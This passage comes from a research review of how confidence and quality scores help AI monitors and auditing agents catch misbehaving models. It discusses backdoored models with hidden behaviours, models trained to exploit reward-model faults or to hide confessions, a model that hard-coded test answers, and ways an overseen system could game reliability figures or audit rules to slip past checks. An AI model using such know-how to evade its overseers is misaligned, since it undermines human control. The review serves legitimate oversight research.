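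Recalibration may also stop working when the task changes. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) notes that earlier studies of judges hadn't tested whether a correction fitted on one task works on another. Dey and colleagues tried a method for ordinary question answering that uses a probe's predictions on the new questions to adapt the correction without new labels. On harder maths problems, it improved the scores of a Llama model but produced no clear gain for Qwen.

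### Returning the score to the agent

These results measure the scores themselves, but *Proxy Confidence* also tested whether an agent does better when it sees them. After each action, the agent received the real result and the second model's score for that action, and could continue, check or try something else. It used the score to choose the next step in its own task, so it wasn't an overseer.

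The agent did 193 shell tasks, in which it typed commands to find information on a computer or change its files, and 417 app tasks, in which it wrote Python code to operate simulated apps. With the combined score, success rose from 0.399 to 0.518 on the shell tasks and from 0.595 to 0.731 on the app tasks. Both increases are very unlikely to be due to chance.

But an agent might do better simply because a score reminds it that it could be wrong, so the study used two controls. In one, the agent was told that a system was auditing its steps but saw no score. In the other, it saw a random number between 0 and 1 instead of the real score. The improvement can be credited to the information in the real score only if that score helps more than a random one.

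| What the agent saw with each result | Shell tasks | App tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No score | 0.399 | 0.595 |
| An announcement of the audit, but no number | 0.389 | not tested |
| A random number | 0.440 | 0.727 |
| Verdict | 0.430 | not tested |
| Likelihood adjusted for the request | 0.472 | not tested |
| Likelihood | 0.497 | not tested |
| Combined score | 0.518 | 0.731 |

On the shell tasks, announcing the audit made no difference, and the random number's small benefit could be due to chance. The combined score beat the random number by 0.078 (95% interval 0.031 to 0.124), while the verdict alone did no better than the random number. So the agent used the information in the better scores.

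On the app tasks, a random number helped as much as the real confidence score. Without that control, the score would have seemed to work on these tasks too. The study didn't test announcing an audit without showing a number on these tasks, so the benefit might have come from seeing numbers or just from hearing about an audit.

The authors attribute the difference to how the two kinds of task fail. When Python code in an app task goes wrong, it usually stops with an error message that describes the problem, so a score adds little. But a faulty shell command can return a plausible but wrong count or list of files. In a published set of earlier runs on the shell tasks, half of the wrong steps produced output with no error text.

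A simpler possible reason is that the score was uninformative on the app tasks. Its AUROC for predicting whether a whole task would succeed was between 0.39 and 0.47 there, no better than chance, compared with 0.64 on the shell tasks. A score with no information in it can't beat a random number, whatever the error messages contain. The authors think the score's poor predictions and its failure to help are connected, but the app tasks can't show whether an accurate score would have helped.

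Another experiment in the study supports their explanation more directly. After finishing a task, agents saw the second model's scores for their calls and could correct the calls. The control attached the same scores to the wrong calls, which is stricter than using random numbers because it preserves the scores' range and spread. When the agents couldn't check a call themselves, both agents tested did better with correctly placed scores than with misplaced ones. When they could repeat the calculation or reread the tool's real output, the scores didn't help.

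An overseer that can rerun a suspicious command may also gain little from a confidence score on it. An overseer that can only read a finished transcript is more like the agents the scores helped.

### When a score points the wrong way

A likelihood score can be lower for correct outputs than for wrong ones. Suppose a user asks for a price in Swiss francs and the agent leaves the currency set to dollars. If dollars are the usual choice, the second model may assign a higher probability to the wrong call than to the right one. *Proxy Confidence* found settings where this happened often enough that a high score was a sign of error.

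A reversed score still contains information, since inverting a score with an AUROC of 0.3 gives one of 0.7. But an overseer that doesn't know about the reversal will trust the worst outputs most, which is more harmful than having no score. The paper therefore warns developers to check the score's direction on labelled examples from each new setting and never to assume it carries over from another. This could be difficult for monitors, because developers may have few real examples of sabotage.

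### Warnings that spoil good work

Even an accurate score can make an agent perform worse. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to predict whether an agent would fail. Its AUROC was 0.94 on new tasks of the kinds it had trained on. When it estimated the chance of failure at above 60%, a program either undid the agent's last action or added a warning to what the agent read next. The study tested ordinary agents, not overseers.

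On questions that required combining several facts, warnings cut MiniMax-M2.1's success rate from 64% to between 35% and 37%. Qwen-3-8B's fell from 57% to about 50%, and GLM-4.7's from 70% to 67%. The only clear improvement was on simulated household tasks, which the agents nearly always failed. There, warnings raised Qwen's success rate from 5.8% to 8.6%.

Suppose a share *p* of tasks would fail without warnings. If warnings rescue a share *r* of those and spoil a share *d* of the tasks that would have succeeded, the success rate changes by

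$$p\,r - (1-p)\,d.$$

This is positive only when *p* is greater than *d*/(*r* + *d*). In a pilot with Qwen on 50 household tasks, *r* was about 12% and *d* about 56%, so intervention could help only if the agent failed more than 82% of the time. The agent actually failed 89% of the time. The estimate of *d* is very rough, because only about five of the 50 tasks succeeded without intervention.

The same formula applies to the shell tasks in *Proxy Confidence*. Without scores, the agent succeeded on 77 tasks and failed 116. With the combined score, it succeeded on 29 of the tasks it had failed (25%) and failed 6 of the tasks it had completed (8%). At those rates, the score would be worth showing if the agent failed more than about 24% of its tasks without it. If the agent failed only 10%, showing the score would lower its success rate by about 4.5 percentage points. Some tasks would have turned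 out differently on any second run, so these rates overstate how often the score itself changed the outcome.

Vasudev and colleagues' agents received only warnings, whereas the shell agent saw a score after every step, including reassuring scores. This may have made the shell agent less likely to abandon good work. An auditing agent could have the same problem as MiniMax if frequent low scores lead it to drop a correct line of investigation.

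### Judges shown an earlier score

No published test seems to have put a probe's or classifier's score in the prompt of a monitor of AI agents and compared the monitor's performance with that of the score alone. The nearest study of overseers is *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026), in which eight models graded 20 AI-written texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. In one condition, the prompt described the text as a revision and included an attempt number and a "prior score". The judges didn't know that this score was a random number below 4.

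Seven of the eight judges gave lower grades when they saw the prior score. Claude Sonnet 4.5's average fell by 0.71 points and its pass rate by 22 percentage points, while Llama-3.1-8B was unaffected. On one creative-writing task, GPT-4.1's grade fell by about the same amount whether the prior score was 1.0 or 3.9. The prompt also mentioned a revision and an attempt number, so the score may not have caused all of the drop. Still, a judge's response to information in its prompt can depend on more than how informative that information is.

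The same researchers then tested GPT-4.1 on 441 business messages that people had sorted into three categories and an older classifier had also labelled. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of the classifier's mistakes when it saw only the messages, but 11.3% when it also saw the classifier's wrong labels. On messages the classifier had labelled correctly, showing GPT-4.1 a false label lowered its accuracy from 76.3% to 68.5%.

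Every label in this test was wrong, so giving the labels any weight could only do harm. The experiment doesn't measure how much correct labels would have helped. In practice, following the classifier would have been reasonable, because it was right on 219 of the 441 messages and GPT-4.1 alone was right on 215.

Telling GPT-4.1 to disregard the earlier judgement had mixed results. On the messages with false labels, its accuracy was 74.4% whether or not it saw the label, so the instruction seems to have worked. When GPT-4.1 graded a summary, the same instruction stopped the size of the prior score from affecting the grade, but the grade still fell by 0.46 points, compared with 0.43 without the instruction.

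### Putting a classifier's score in the prompt

*When Does a Classifier Help an LLM?* (Datta and Prahallad, 2026) makes the comparison that is missing for monitors, but on credit risk. Claude Sonnet 5 estimated which of 2,000 credit-card clients would fail to pay. Its AUROC was 0.719 when it was given the client's records and 12 examples, and 0.782 when it was given a shorter list of facts and the prediction of a random forest, a standard kind of classifier. The random forest alone had an AUROC of 0.790.

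So the language model used the score well but ranked clients slightly worse than the score did alone. It caught 49% of the defaulters, compared with the forest's 37%, but a developer could get a similar benefit by changing the forest's cut-off. The researchers also retrained the forest to give defaulters more weight. On a larger test set, the retrained forest had a better balance of defaulters caught and false alarms than the language model with the score had on the 2,000 clients.

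Sonnet responded to this score far more than agents had responded to standing reliability labels, possibly because each of the 12 examples included the forest's prediction and the real outcome, which showed how the two were related. The score was also a direct answer to the question, whereas a reliability label is advice about another source's answer.

The language model was given only facts that the forest also had, so it could add little. Adding two more classifiers didn't help either, because their predictions were highly correlated with the forest's. A monitor and a probe use different evidence, so each can add more to the other. McKenzie and colleagues found that averaging the two scores outside the prompt worked better than using either score alone, except when the monitor was the most expensive model they tested.

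Probes have since become much stronger. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) built probes to detect when a model says something it believes is false, and tested them on agents with secret instructions to pursue a harmful side task. After each action, they added a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's scores for the answers "yes" and "no". The best probe had an AUROC of 0.987, against 0.977 for the strongest monitor that read only the agent's actions. A monitor that reads such an accurate score has little room to improve on it, and its judgments may be less accurate than the score alone.

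The case for showing a monitor the score is stronger when the monitor can't answer the question from the text alone. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained two models with different hidden goals and had both deny having one of those goals. One model was lying and the other was telling the truth, but their transcripts had the same structure, so a monitor reading them could only guess which was which. The probe distinguished the lies from the true denials with an AUROC of 0.995.

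## Does rating the quality of an explanation help the auditor who reads it?

A tool call is either right or wrong, so it is clear what its confidence score should measure. But an explanation can be good in one way and bad in another. Suppose a tool attributes a model's refusal to six alarming words in the user's request. The request may contain all six words, but the model may have refused for a different reason.

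An explanation quality score can measure at least four properties.

| Property | How to test it | What a high score leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The claims are true of the source | Check each claim against the picture, text or transcript | Whether these are the claims that matter |
| The original signal can be rebuilt from it | Have a second model rebuild it from the explanation alone | Whether each claim is true |
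| It rules out alternatives | Measure how well it would support other answers | Whether its claims are true |
| It helps predict behaviour in changed conditions | Change the situation and compare the prediction with what happens | Whether it describes the real cause |

A developer could call any of these "quality", and an auditing agent that reads "quality: 0.84" won't know which one it is.

### Judging answers about unseen pictures

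The best evidence that such scores can help comes from people, not automated overseers. *Believing without Seeing* (He, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) studied vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. Online workers saw a question, a model's answer and its explanation, but not the picture, and had to decide whether the answer was right. Blind people who use these models are in the same position, and so is an auditor who reads a description of activations.

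The researchers computed two scores. One, visual fidelity, measures whether the details in the explanation are in the picture. One model turns the explanation into yes-or-no questions about visible details, and a second model, which has the picture, answers them. The score is the share of "yes" answers.

Contrastiveness measures whether the explanation rules out the other possible answers. A model removes every mention of those answers from the explanation, and another estimates the probability that the remaining text implies each one. If *E* is the edited explanation and $a_0$ is the answer the model chose, the score is

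$$\frac{P(E \text{ implies } a_0)}{\sum_j P(E \text{ implies } a_j)}.$$

In one example, a model wrongly answered that a photograph showed noon. Its explanation mentioned a clock, without giving the time, and shadows that supposedly showed the sun at its highest point. The explanation implied "noon" with probability 0.98, but it also implied "afternoon", the right answer, with probability 0.72. The explanation's contrastiveness was therefore only 0.57. Its visual fidelity was 0.50, so the product of the two scores was just under 0.3.

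In the main experiment, 30 workers in each condition made 300 judgements, half of them about right answers and half about wrong ones. They could also choose "unsure", but the accuracy figures below exclude those responses. The acceptance rates for right answers follow from the other published figures.

| Shown with the explanation | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
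| No score | 60.7% | 78.7% | 59.1% |
| Random score | 50.7% | 69.3% | 59.9% |
| Visual fidelity | 58.7% | 82.7% | 62.9% |
| Contrastiveness | 56.7% | 84.7% | 64.1% |
| Product of the two | 45.3% | 81.3% | 70.2% |

The product raised accuracy by 11.1 percentage points compared with no score, and lowered the rate at which workers accepted wrong answers by 15.4 points. But a random score, the same control that *Proxy Confidence* used, lowered that rate by 10 points. The remaining 5.4-point difference could easily be due to chance.

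The random score made people accept fewer answers, both right and wrong, so their accuracy hardly changed. When they saw the product of visual fidelity and contrastiveness instead, they rejected more wrong answers and kept accepting the right ones, and their accuracy was 10.3 points higher than with the random score. If measured only by how often people accepted wrong answers, the random score would have looked better than either visual fidelity or contrastiveness alone.

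He and colleagues also showed workers the same information in words. Instead of the visual fidelity number, workers read up to two details that the checking model had confirmed and up to two that it had not. Workers' accuracy rose from 62.9% to 68.6%, and their acceptance of wrong answers fell from 58.7% to 45.3%. On VizWiz, a set of questions that blind people had asked about their own photographs, accuracy rose from 64.7% to 69.1%.

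For contrastiveness, words did worse than a number. Workers who read a list of the other answers the explanation supported were right 61.3% of the time, compared with 64.1% for those who saw the number. They also rejected nearly twice as many right answers. The list of rival answers may simply have created doubt, without showing readers what was wrong with the explanation as a list of failed details does.

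Changing the score's name mattered less than changing the score itself. When four different scores had the same label, the better calibrated ones tended to help the auditor more. Calibration error explained about 60% of the variation in accuracy, but four scores are too few to establish a trend.

In a further study, workers judged each answer first on its own, then with the explanation, and finally with a score as well. When the visual fidelity score appeared, the share who were unsure fell from 19% to 5%, but accuracy among those who gave a definite answer stayed at about 63%. The late score seems mainly to have made people more decisive, but workers could earn a bonus only in the last step, which gave them a reason to stop answering "unsure" whatever the score was.

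On the VizWiz questions, GPT-4o's answers that were marked right had an average product score 0.08 lower than those marked wrong, the opposite of what a good score should produce. The difference wasn't statistically significant, and He and colleagues blame the answer key. For a photograph of Toronto, for example, the key accepted "tall buildings" but not "downtown Toronto". An expert looked at 20 of the answers marked wrong that had a visual fidelity above 0.9, and judged 12 of them valid. A developer who checks a quality score against poor labels may therefore reject a good scoring method.

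The same inspection showed that explanations can have high visual fidelity even when the answers are wrong. For the two weaker models, only 5 and 3 of the 20 answers were valid, yet nearly every detail in the explanations for the wrong answers had passed the check.

A visual fidelity rating can give the reader information they lack, because the model that checks the explanation has the picture. Explanations of activations can't be checked this way, because nobody has a readable original to compare them with.

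### Turning activations into text

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid this problem by testing whether an activation can be rebuilt from its explanation. A natural language autoencoder has two parts, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives one activation in place of a word and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The reconstructor reads only those paragraphs and tries to reproduce the activation. Training rewards the verbaliser when the reconstruction is close to the original.

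The researchers report the quality of the reconstruction as the fraction of variance explained,

$$1 - \frac{E\|h - \hat{h}\|^2}{E\|h - \bar{h}\|^2},$$

where *h* is the original activation, $\hat{h}$ the rebuilt one and $\bar{h}$ the average over many activations. Always guessing the average would score 0, and perfect reconstruction would score 1. Their autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8.

The text can score well without being true or even readable. To make it readable, the researchers first trained the verbaliser on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote. They then tested the explanations in other ways.

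One test used a sum whose answer was 491. The researchers rigged Claude Opus 4.6's code tool to return 492, but the model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. By contrast, many agents in Yang and colleagues' experiments repeated the wrong number. The explanations suggested that Opus had worked out 491 before it called the tool. A separate method, which traces how internal features influence an answer, supported this.

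The researchers can also edit an explanation and see whether the model's behaviour changes to match. In one test, the system prompt offered a reward for even numbers, and Opus usually gave an even number when asked for an odd one. The explanations mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation, turned both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations. Opus then gave odd numbers much more often, and a random change of the same kind had less effect. This is evidence that the explanation described something the model was using, though the behaviour was fragile and did not recur when they ran the prompt through Anthropic's public service.

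### Success in an auditing game

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then gave the autoencoder to an auditing agent, so this experiment did test an automated overseer. The target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Anthropic had trained to exploit faults in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. The target's training data included documents about an invented research paper that listed 52 such faults. The auditing agent, based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, succeeded if its report established that the target knew it was exploiting documented faults.

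Agents with the autoencoder could win without access to the training data, which agents with earlier tools could not reliably do. In a typical win, the agent got the target to show one of its faults, adding chocolate to a recipe, and then found explanations that described this as a known reward-model bias. Agents with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into a large set of features, found features for individual faults but not the general idea behind them.

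The autoencoder's advantage had limits. When agents could search only the first stage of the training data, which contained the invented documents, the search worked well without the autoencoder. The autoencoder also didn't significantly increase the number of odd behaviours that agents found. An autoencoder trained on a later layer produced no mention of reward models. The researchers had chosen the earlier layer because previous work had found the idea of reward models there, and an auditor of an unfamiliar model wouldn't have that guidance.

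The grading may also have favoured the new tool, because the researchers extended an earlier grading rule to give credit for evidence from inside the model. The old rule undercounted such evidence, and they checked the new one against 22 reports they had graded by hand.

### A score of 0.84 with few grounded details

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, July 2026) audited an autoencoder that others had released for Qwen-2.5-7B. The autoencoder's explanations had a reconstruction score of 0.84, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

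The audit took 1,517 specific claims from these explanations, changed each one to a false alternative and rebuilt the activation. For example, a claim that the text mentions one Korean king might become a claim that it mentions another. If the reconstruction got noticeably worse, the audit called the original claim "grounded", meaning the score depends on it. About 2% of the claims were grounded at the middle of three thresholds, compared with 1.6% at the strictest and 4.2% at the loosest.

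The true share is probably higher, because the test detected only 28% of the topics that Dingeto knew were in the activation. If it misses specific claims at the same rate, the true share would be nearer 8% than 2%, which is still low. The score stayed high when Dingeto paraphrased the explanations but fell sharply when he removed the content words, so it seems to depend on the gist of the text.

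Whether a claim is grounded does not establish whether it is true. Dingeto trained small autoencoders on invented stories and market scenes, where the true content of every activation was known. In all five runs with standard training, the verbaliser and reconstructor developed private codes, in which the verbaliser used a false word that the reconstructor had learned to decode. When Dingeto switched to a separately trained reconstructor, the share of coded claims that counted as grounded fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true claims remained grounded.

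Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of such codes in their autoencoders for Claude. Paraphrasing the explanations or translating them into French made reconstruction only slightly worse. It would probably have suffered more if the meaning were hidden in particular words.

The 2% figure is compatible with the success in the auditing game. To win, the agent had to discover that the target knew about faults in reward models. That is a theme, and these explanations convey themes better than details. The autoencoder did not help agents list more of the specific behaviours, which fits Dingeto's finding that the details are weak. But the two studies used different models, so this is only a plausible way to reconcile their results.

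### More useful and less accurate

*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, September 2026) measured how useful explanations are separately from whether they are true. One AI judge saw only the explanation and answered questions about the text that had produced the activation, such as its topic or tense, or picked the text's real continuation from ten candidates. Another judge saw both the explanation and the text, and checked each claim in the explanation against the text. The table shows the results for four released autoencoders.

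| Model explained | Questions about the text answered correctly | Continuation picked correctly | Claims unsupported or contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.4% | 98.0% | 92.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 84.7% | 96.6% | 83.1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85.7% | 98.2% | 76.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7% | 99.0% | 76.4% |

So an explanation can let a reader pick the right continuation almost every time even when most of its claims have no support in the source text. One text gave the real name of a performer known as Jonn Hart. The explanation correctly indicated that a real name was coming but gave three invented ones.

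Lek and colleagues also trained new autoencoders on three open models. As reconstruction improved, the explanations became more useful but contained more unsupported claims and writing faults. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly the same during training. The studies used different models and different judges, so the increase may not be universal, but neither found that better reconstruction made the claims more accurate.

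Part of the reason is mathematical. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point left, right, up or down, and the explanation correctly states that it points left or right. This rules out half the possibilities. But the reconstructor has to choose one direction, and if all the activations have length 1, its lowest possible expected error is

$$2 - 2\,\|\mu\|,$$

where *μ* is the average of the remaining possibilities. Left and right cancel out, so *μ* is zero and the error is 2, the same as with no explanation. The verbaliser earns nothing for this correct and informative statement. Lek and colleagues propose a different training method that does reward such information. In their tests it kept most of the gain in usefulness and slowed the growth of unsupported claims.

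A source-support score counts any claim that the text doesn't state or imply as unsupported, even if the claim is true of the model. For example, an explanation might correctly report that a model suspects it is being tested, but the claim will lower the score if nothing in the transcript indicates that suspicion. An auditor reads explanations of activations to learn what the transcript leaves out, so a filter that removed every unsupported claim could remove the most valuable ones. Because unsupported claims can be true, the percentages in the last column of the table don't measure how often the explanations are wrong about the model.

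An auditing agent that saw "reconstruction: 0.84" next to an explanation might treat each sentence as 84% likely to be true. This would be a serious mistake even if the score were accurate, because the score measures a different property. An agent that saw no score might remain cautious.

### Better notes for the same explanations

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' analysis suggests more useful advice. Claims about the theme of a text were true more often than claims about names or quotations. A claim that recurred in the explanations of several neighbouring tokens was more likely to be true than one that appeared once. Deleting a true claim damaged the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to test any single claim well.

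A developer could turn the first two findings into a short note: "Trust themes more than details, and trust repeated claims more than isolated ones." An agent could follow this by reading explanations for several tokens before believing any of them. None of these studies compared agents with and without such a note.

Dingeto tried to get a reliable score for each claim. He trained a small model, Pythia-160M, so that probes could easily detect whether certain chosen words had appeared in its recent text. A separate probe then checked the verbaliser's claims about those words and ranked true claims above false ones with an AUROC of 0.965, compared with 0.823 without the extra training. This training gave no advantage for other words. An auditor could use such a score to accept or reject single claims, but only claims about content that developers had thought of before training, which may well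 not include a hidden motive.

### Auditing agents that didn't benefit from good tools

Even accurate evidence doesn't always help the agent that receives it. To measure this, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with hidden behaviours in *AuditBench*. They implanted 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, using two methods to train each behaviour and two to train the model not to confess it.

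An auditing agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated each model. It could always chat with the model, and in 12 of the 13 set-ups it also had an extra tool. At the end it made up to ten guesses and succeeded if any matched the hidden behaviour. The researchers ran it 16 times on each model with each set-up. The table gives the success rates for nine of the set-ups.

| Extra tool | Success rate |
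|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Raw text completion, user sampling or prefilling, used directly | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Raw text completion with prompts written by another model | 58.0% |
| User sampling with contexts written by another model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with prompts written by another model | 51.6% |
| Reports from Petri | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

In raw text completion, the model continues a document outside the chat format. In user sampling, it writes the user's next message. Prefilling forces the first words of the model's reply. Petri is an automated tool that holds many probing conversations and summarises the most worrying ones. Honesty steering changes the model's activations to make it more honest.

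Interpretability tools did worse than the best of these. On average, they helped with the easiest quarter of the models and hurt performance on the two groups trained more strongly not to confess. But they helped considerably in some individual cases. With one model that was sceptical of AI regulation, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs without extra tools, in 8 with a sparse autoencoder, and in 14 with an activation oracle, a language model trained to describe activations.

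AuditBench's main prompts gave the agent no error rates. They referred it to each tool's documentation for "how to interpret its results" and included the instruction "Do not spend turns using a tool just because it exists." AuditBench therefore doesn't test whether providing error rates helps, but its account of how the tools failed gives some idea of where doing so might help.

The researchers used a quality score outside the prompt. A language model rated how well the sparse autoencoder's features at each token fitted a common theme, from 0 to 1, and a program discarded tokens that scored below 0.4. Lower thresholds let through too much noise, and higher ones discarded too many tokens. The filtered tool still gave the agent little benefit on any group of models. The rating measured coherence, but coherent features can be irrelevant to the hidden behaviour.

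#### Agents didn't use the tools enough

In two-thirds of the runs that offered raw text completion, the agent never used it. Agents that had prefilling often chose opening words the model would probably have written anyway.

An agent told that a tool works well might be more willing to try it, but wouldn't learn how to write better prompts. Better prompts seem to be much of what the extra model supplied when success rose from about 35% to between 52% and 58%. Advice on how to use the tool, with examples, would address the problem more directly. The instruction not to use tools for their own sake may also have discouraged agents from using them, and Sheshadri and colleagues did not test the agent without that instruction.

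#### Noisy tools led agents astray

Models under honesty steering often confessed to faults they didn't have, and agents wasted effort investigating these confessions. Giving agents an error rate looks most promising in this case. Suppose steering produces a confession of self-preservation from 50% of models that have this tendency and 40% of models that don't. The likelihood ratio is 1.25, so an agent that thought the tendency 10% likely should raise its estimate only to 12%. An agent that knew these rates would have little reason to pursue the confession.

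AuditBench could supply rough figures. Each behaviour was implanted in four of its 56 models, so developers could count how often a tool points to that behaviour in those four and in the other 52. Four models are too few for a precise true positive rate, and some of the 52 may have a similar tendency from their original training. The rates would also depend on how the model was trained. Average success across the tools was 51.3% on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest, and an auditor of a real model wouldn't know which group it resembled.

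Petri distracted agents in a different way. Its standard scenarios mostly give a model chances to commit sabotage, so its reports drew attention to motives such as self-preservation. Agents that read the reports questioned the target about a third as often as agents that didn't. They identified the habit of deferring to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for agents without extra tools. But they identified a strong concern for animal welfare in only 37 runs, compared with 60 for agents without extra tools.

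A single error rate for Petri would hide this pattern. A more useful note would describe what the tool covers: "These conversations mostly test for sabotage. If a behaviour doesn't appear here, that is only weak evidence that the model lacks it." Cabrera and colleagues had mixed results when they warned people about particular kinds of case, and Yang and colleagues found that agents hardly responded to labels unless their instructions mentioned them. So the note might also need an instruction to keep exploring.

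#### Agents saw the evidence and missed its meaning

One model cheated by writing the expected test answers into its programs. The sparse autoencoder found relevant features, related to the input and output formats of programming competitions, but agents asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. Another model became increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation. Petri's summaries described this directly, but agents mistook it for a habit of pleasing the user.

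A reliability note can do little here. The evidence was already accurate, and a high score on the programming features would at most have led the agent to spend more time on them. It would still have had to think of checking test cases. A stronger agent than Haiku 4.5 might think of that, since Haiku 4.5 was a small model even when the researchers chose it.

The gap also affects how developers rate a tool. To save money, Sheshadri and colleagues tuned their tools with quick tests that measured whether the output contained evidence of the hidden behaviour. Some tools that did well on these tests didn't help the agent, and Sheshadri and colleagues warn that testing a tool in isolation may be misleading. If a developer put a score from such a test in an agent's prompt, the score would measure the evidence in the tool's output, not how much the output helps the agent.

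### When the transcript is enough

An explanation can also be accurate and relevant but still useless, because the auditor could have learned the same thing by reading the transcript. Karvonen and colleagues published a test for this, CHIVE, in 2026. According to Lek and colleagues, it measures whether interpretability tools, including natural language autoencoders, allow better predictions of how a model will behave in changed conditions than the original text alone.

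The high usefulness scores in Lek and colleagues' study don't settle that question, because their judge could not see the source text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues likewise point out that a language model with the full text would probably do well on all their tests of how informative the explanations are. An auditor who already has the transcript needs to know how much the explanation adds to it, but a score from a reader without the transcript measures only how much information the explanation contains.

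Explanations of activations can add the most when a model has learned something that doesn't appear in its output. The auditing game was such a case, because the target had learned from its training documents that its odd habits were known faults, and this might never come up in an ordinary conversation. When the transcript already shows what the model is likely to do next, even very accurate explanations can add little.

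Scores on individual explanations could help an agent that has the transcript if some explanations add information the transcript lacks and others mislead. If none of them adds anything, the scores can at most lead the agent to skip them. That would still save computing power, since a natural language autoencoder writes about 500 tokens for every activation it explains.

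## Could reliability information be gamed?

In almost all the experiments so far, the researchers produced the error rates and scores themselves and gained nothing by getting them wrong. In everyday use, many of these figures will come from a company that sells the tool, or from an AI system whose training rewards high scores. The figures can be wrong even if nobody intends to cheat, because a developer who keeps whichever version of a tool scores best will keep some that score well for bad reasons along with the good ones.

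### Who supplies the figure

An independent tester has the least to gain from a wrong figure. But if the tool's maker pays for the test and controls access to the tool, a tester that publishes poor results may lose its next contract. The tester's need to protect its reputation with other clients reduces this pressure, and so does having the buyer pay or letting a second tester repeat the work. Even an honest tester's figure can go out of date, and it then does the harm calculated earlier for a misstated error rate.

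A tool's maker can increase sales by making the tool look more reliable than it is, and can do this using only true statements. Suppose a detector really catches 80% of bad cases, and the maker tries it on ten test sets of 50 bad cases each. By luck alone, the best of the ten results will be about 88%, and the maker can publish only that one. The buyer's best protection is to test the detector on cases the maker has never seen. With 200 bad cases, the measured rate will usually be within about 6 percentage points of the true rate.

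A tool that states its own confidence has an incentive to give a wrong figure only if something rewards it for doing so. This can happen if people give higher ratings to answers that sound sure and the developer trains the tool on those ratings. The developer can limit the problem by penalising inaccurate confidence figures during training, or by taking the figure from a separate model.

The system being overseen has the most to gain from gaming reliability information, because a wrong figure could let a harmful action pass. The main safeguard is to compute the figure in a program that the system can't write to, and to treat anything the system writes about its own trustworthiness as a claim to check. The analysis agent that cited "approval from the board" in the Hugging Face case failed to check such a claim. Keeping the program separate doesn't fully protect the figure, because some figures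 still depend on the system's behaviour. For example, a rating of its written reasoning will change if the system starts to write differently.

### Rewarding honest confidence

A developer can't look up how confident a tool really is, but can use a proper scoring rule, a penalty that is lowest on average when the tool reports its real confidence. One example is the Brier score described earlier, which squares the gap between the reported probability and the outcome.

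Suppose a tool's output has a 70% chance of being right.

| Reported confidence | Penalty if right | Penalty if wrong | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |

The honest report has the lowest expected penalty. In general, if the true chance is *q* and the report is *p*, the expected penalty is

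$$(p-q)^2 + q(1-q),$$

and the tool can change only the first term, which is zero when it reports *q*.

Some reasonable-looking penalties don't work. If the developer used the plain difference instead of its square, the expected penalty would be 0.42 for reporting an honest 0.7 but only 0.30 for falsely claiming certainty. A tool trained on that penalty would learn to exaggerate.

The calculation also assumes that the developer finds out whether each output was right. But overseers use confidence scores partly to avoid checking everything, so the rule can end up favoring overstated confidence. In the earlier case, the overseer skips review whenever a tool reports confidence above 0.9. A tool that honestly reports 0.7 is always reviewed and receives an average penalty of 0.21. If it reports 0.95 instead, nobody checks its output and it receives no penalty.

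### Checks that don't depend on the report

In *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) analysed this problem for models that explain their own answers. They tested ordinary models, not overseers. After answering a question, a model rated how much each part of the input had influenced its answer, on a scale from 0 to 1. To check a rating, the researchers altered that part of the input three times and counted how often the answer changed.

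In one case, DeepSeek-V4-Pro read that Helen had failed the maths part of an interview and John had done well, and answered that John was good at maths. It rated the candidates' identities as having no influence, but its answer changed when the researchers altered them. (Swapping the two people could also change which answer is correct, so this isn't proof of prejudice.)

These checks are expensive, so a verifier might concentrate on the parts a model rates as important. That gives the model a reason to leave things out, even under a proper scoring rule, because the checks are noisy. Suppose a part of the input really changes the answer half the time. Three trials can't give a result of exactly one half, so an honest rating of 0.5 has an average penalty of

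$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{3} \approx 0.083$$

each time someone checks it. A rating of zero attracts no check and so no penalty. More trials per check would shrink the penalty for honesty but not remove it.

The researchers considered rewarding the model for each reported influence that the verifier checks, but this would give the model a reason to invent influences. Making the chance of a check independent of the report solved the problem. In the same example, a rating of zero then has an average penalty of 0.333 when checked, compared with 0.083 for the honest rating.

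Zhang and colleagues first tried the rules on a simulated agent that always chose the report with the best expected score. The table gives the share of the agent's ratings that hid an influence, overstated one, or were true, based on test results from 4,000 answers by real models.

| Rule for choosing what to check | Hidden | Overstated | True |
|---|---|---|---|
| More checks on parts rated important | 36.9% | 0% | 63.1% |
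| The same, with a bonus | 0.4% | 63.1% | 36.5% |
| Checks unrelated to the ratings | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The 63.1% of true ratings in the top row is weak evidence that the agent was honest. The agent overstated the same share of parts when it could earn a bonus, which suggests that these parts had no influence. If so, the agent in the top row hid every influence that existed, and its only true ratings were zeros for parts that had none.

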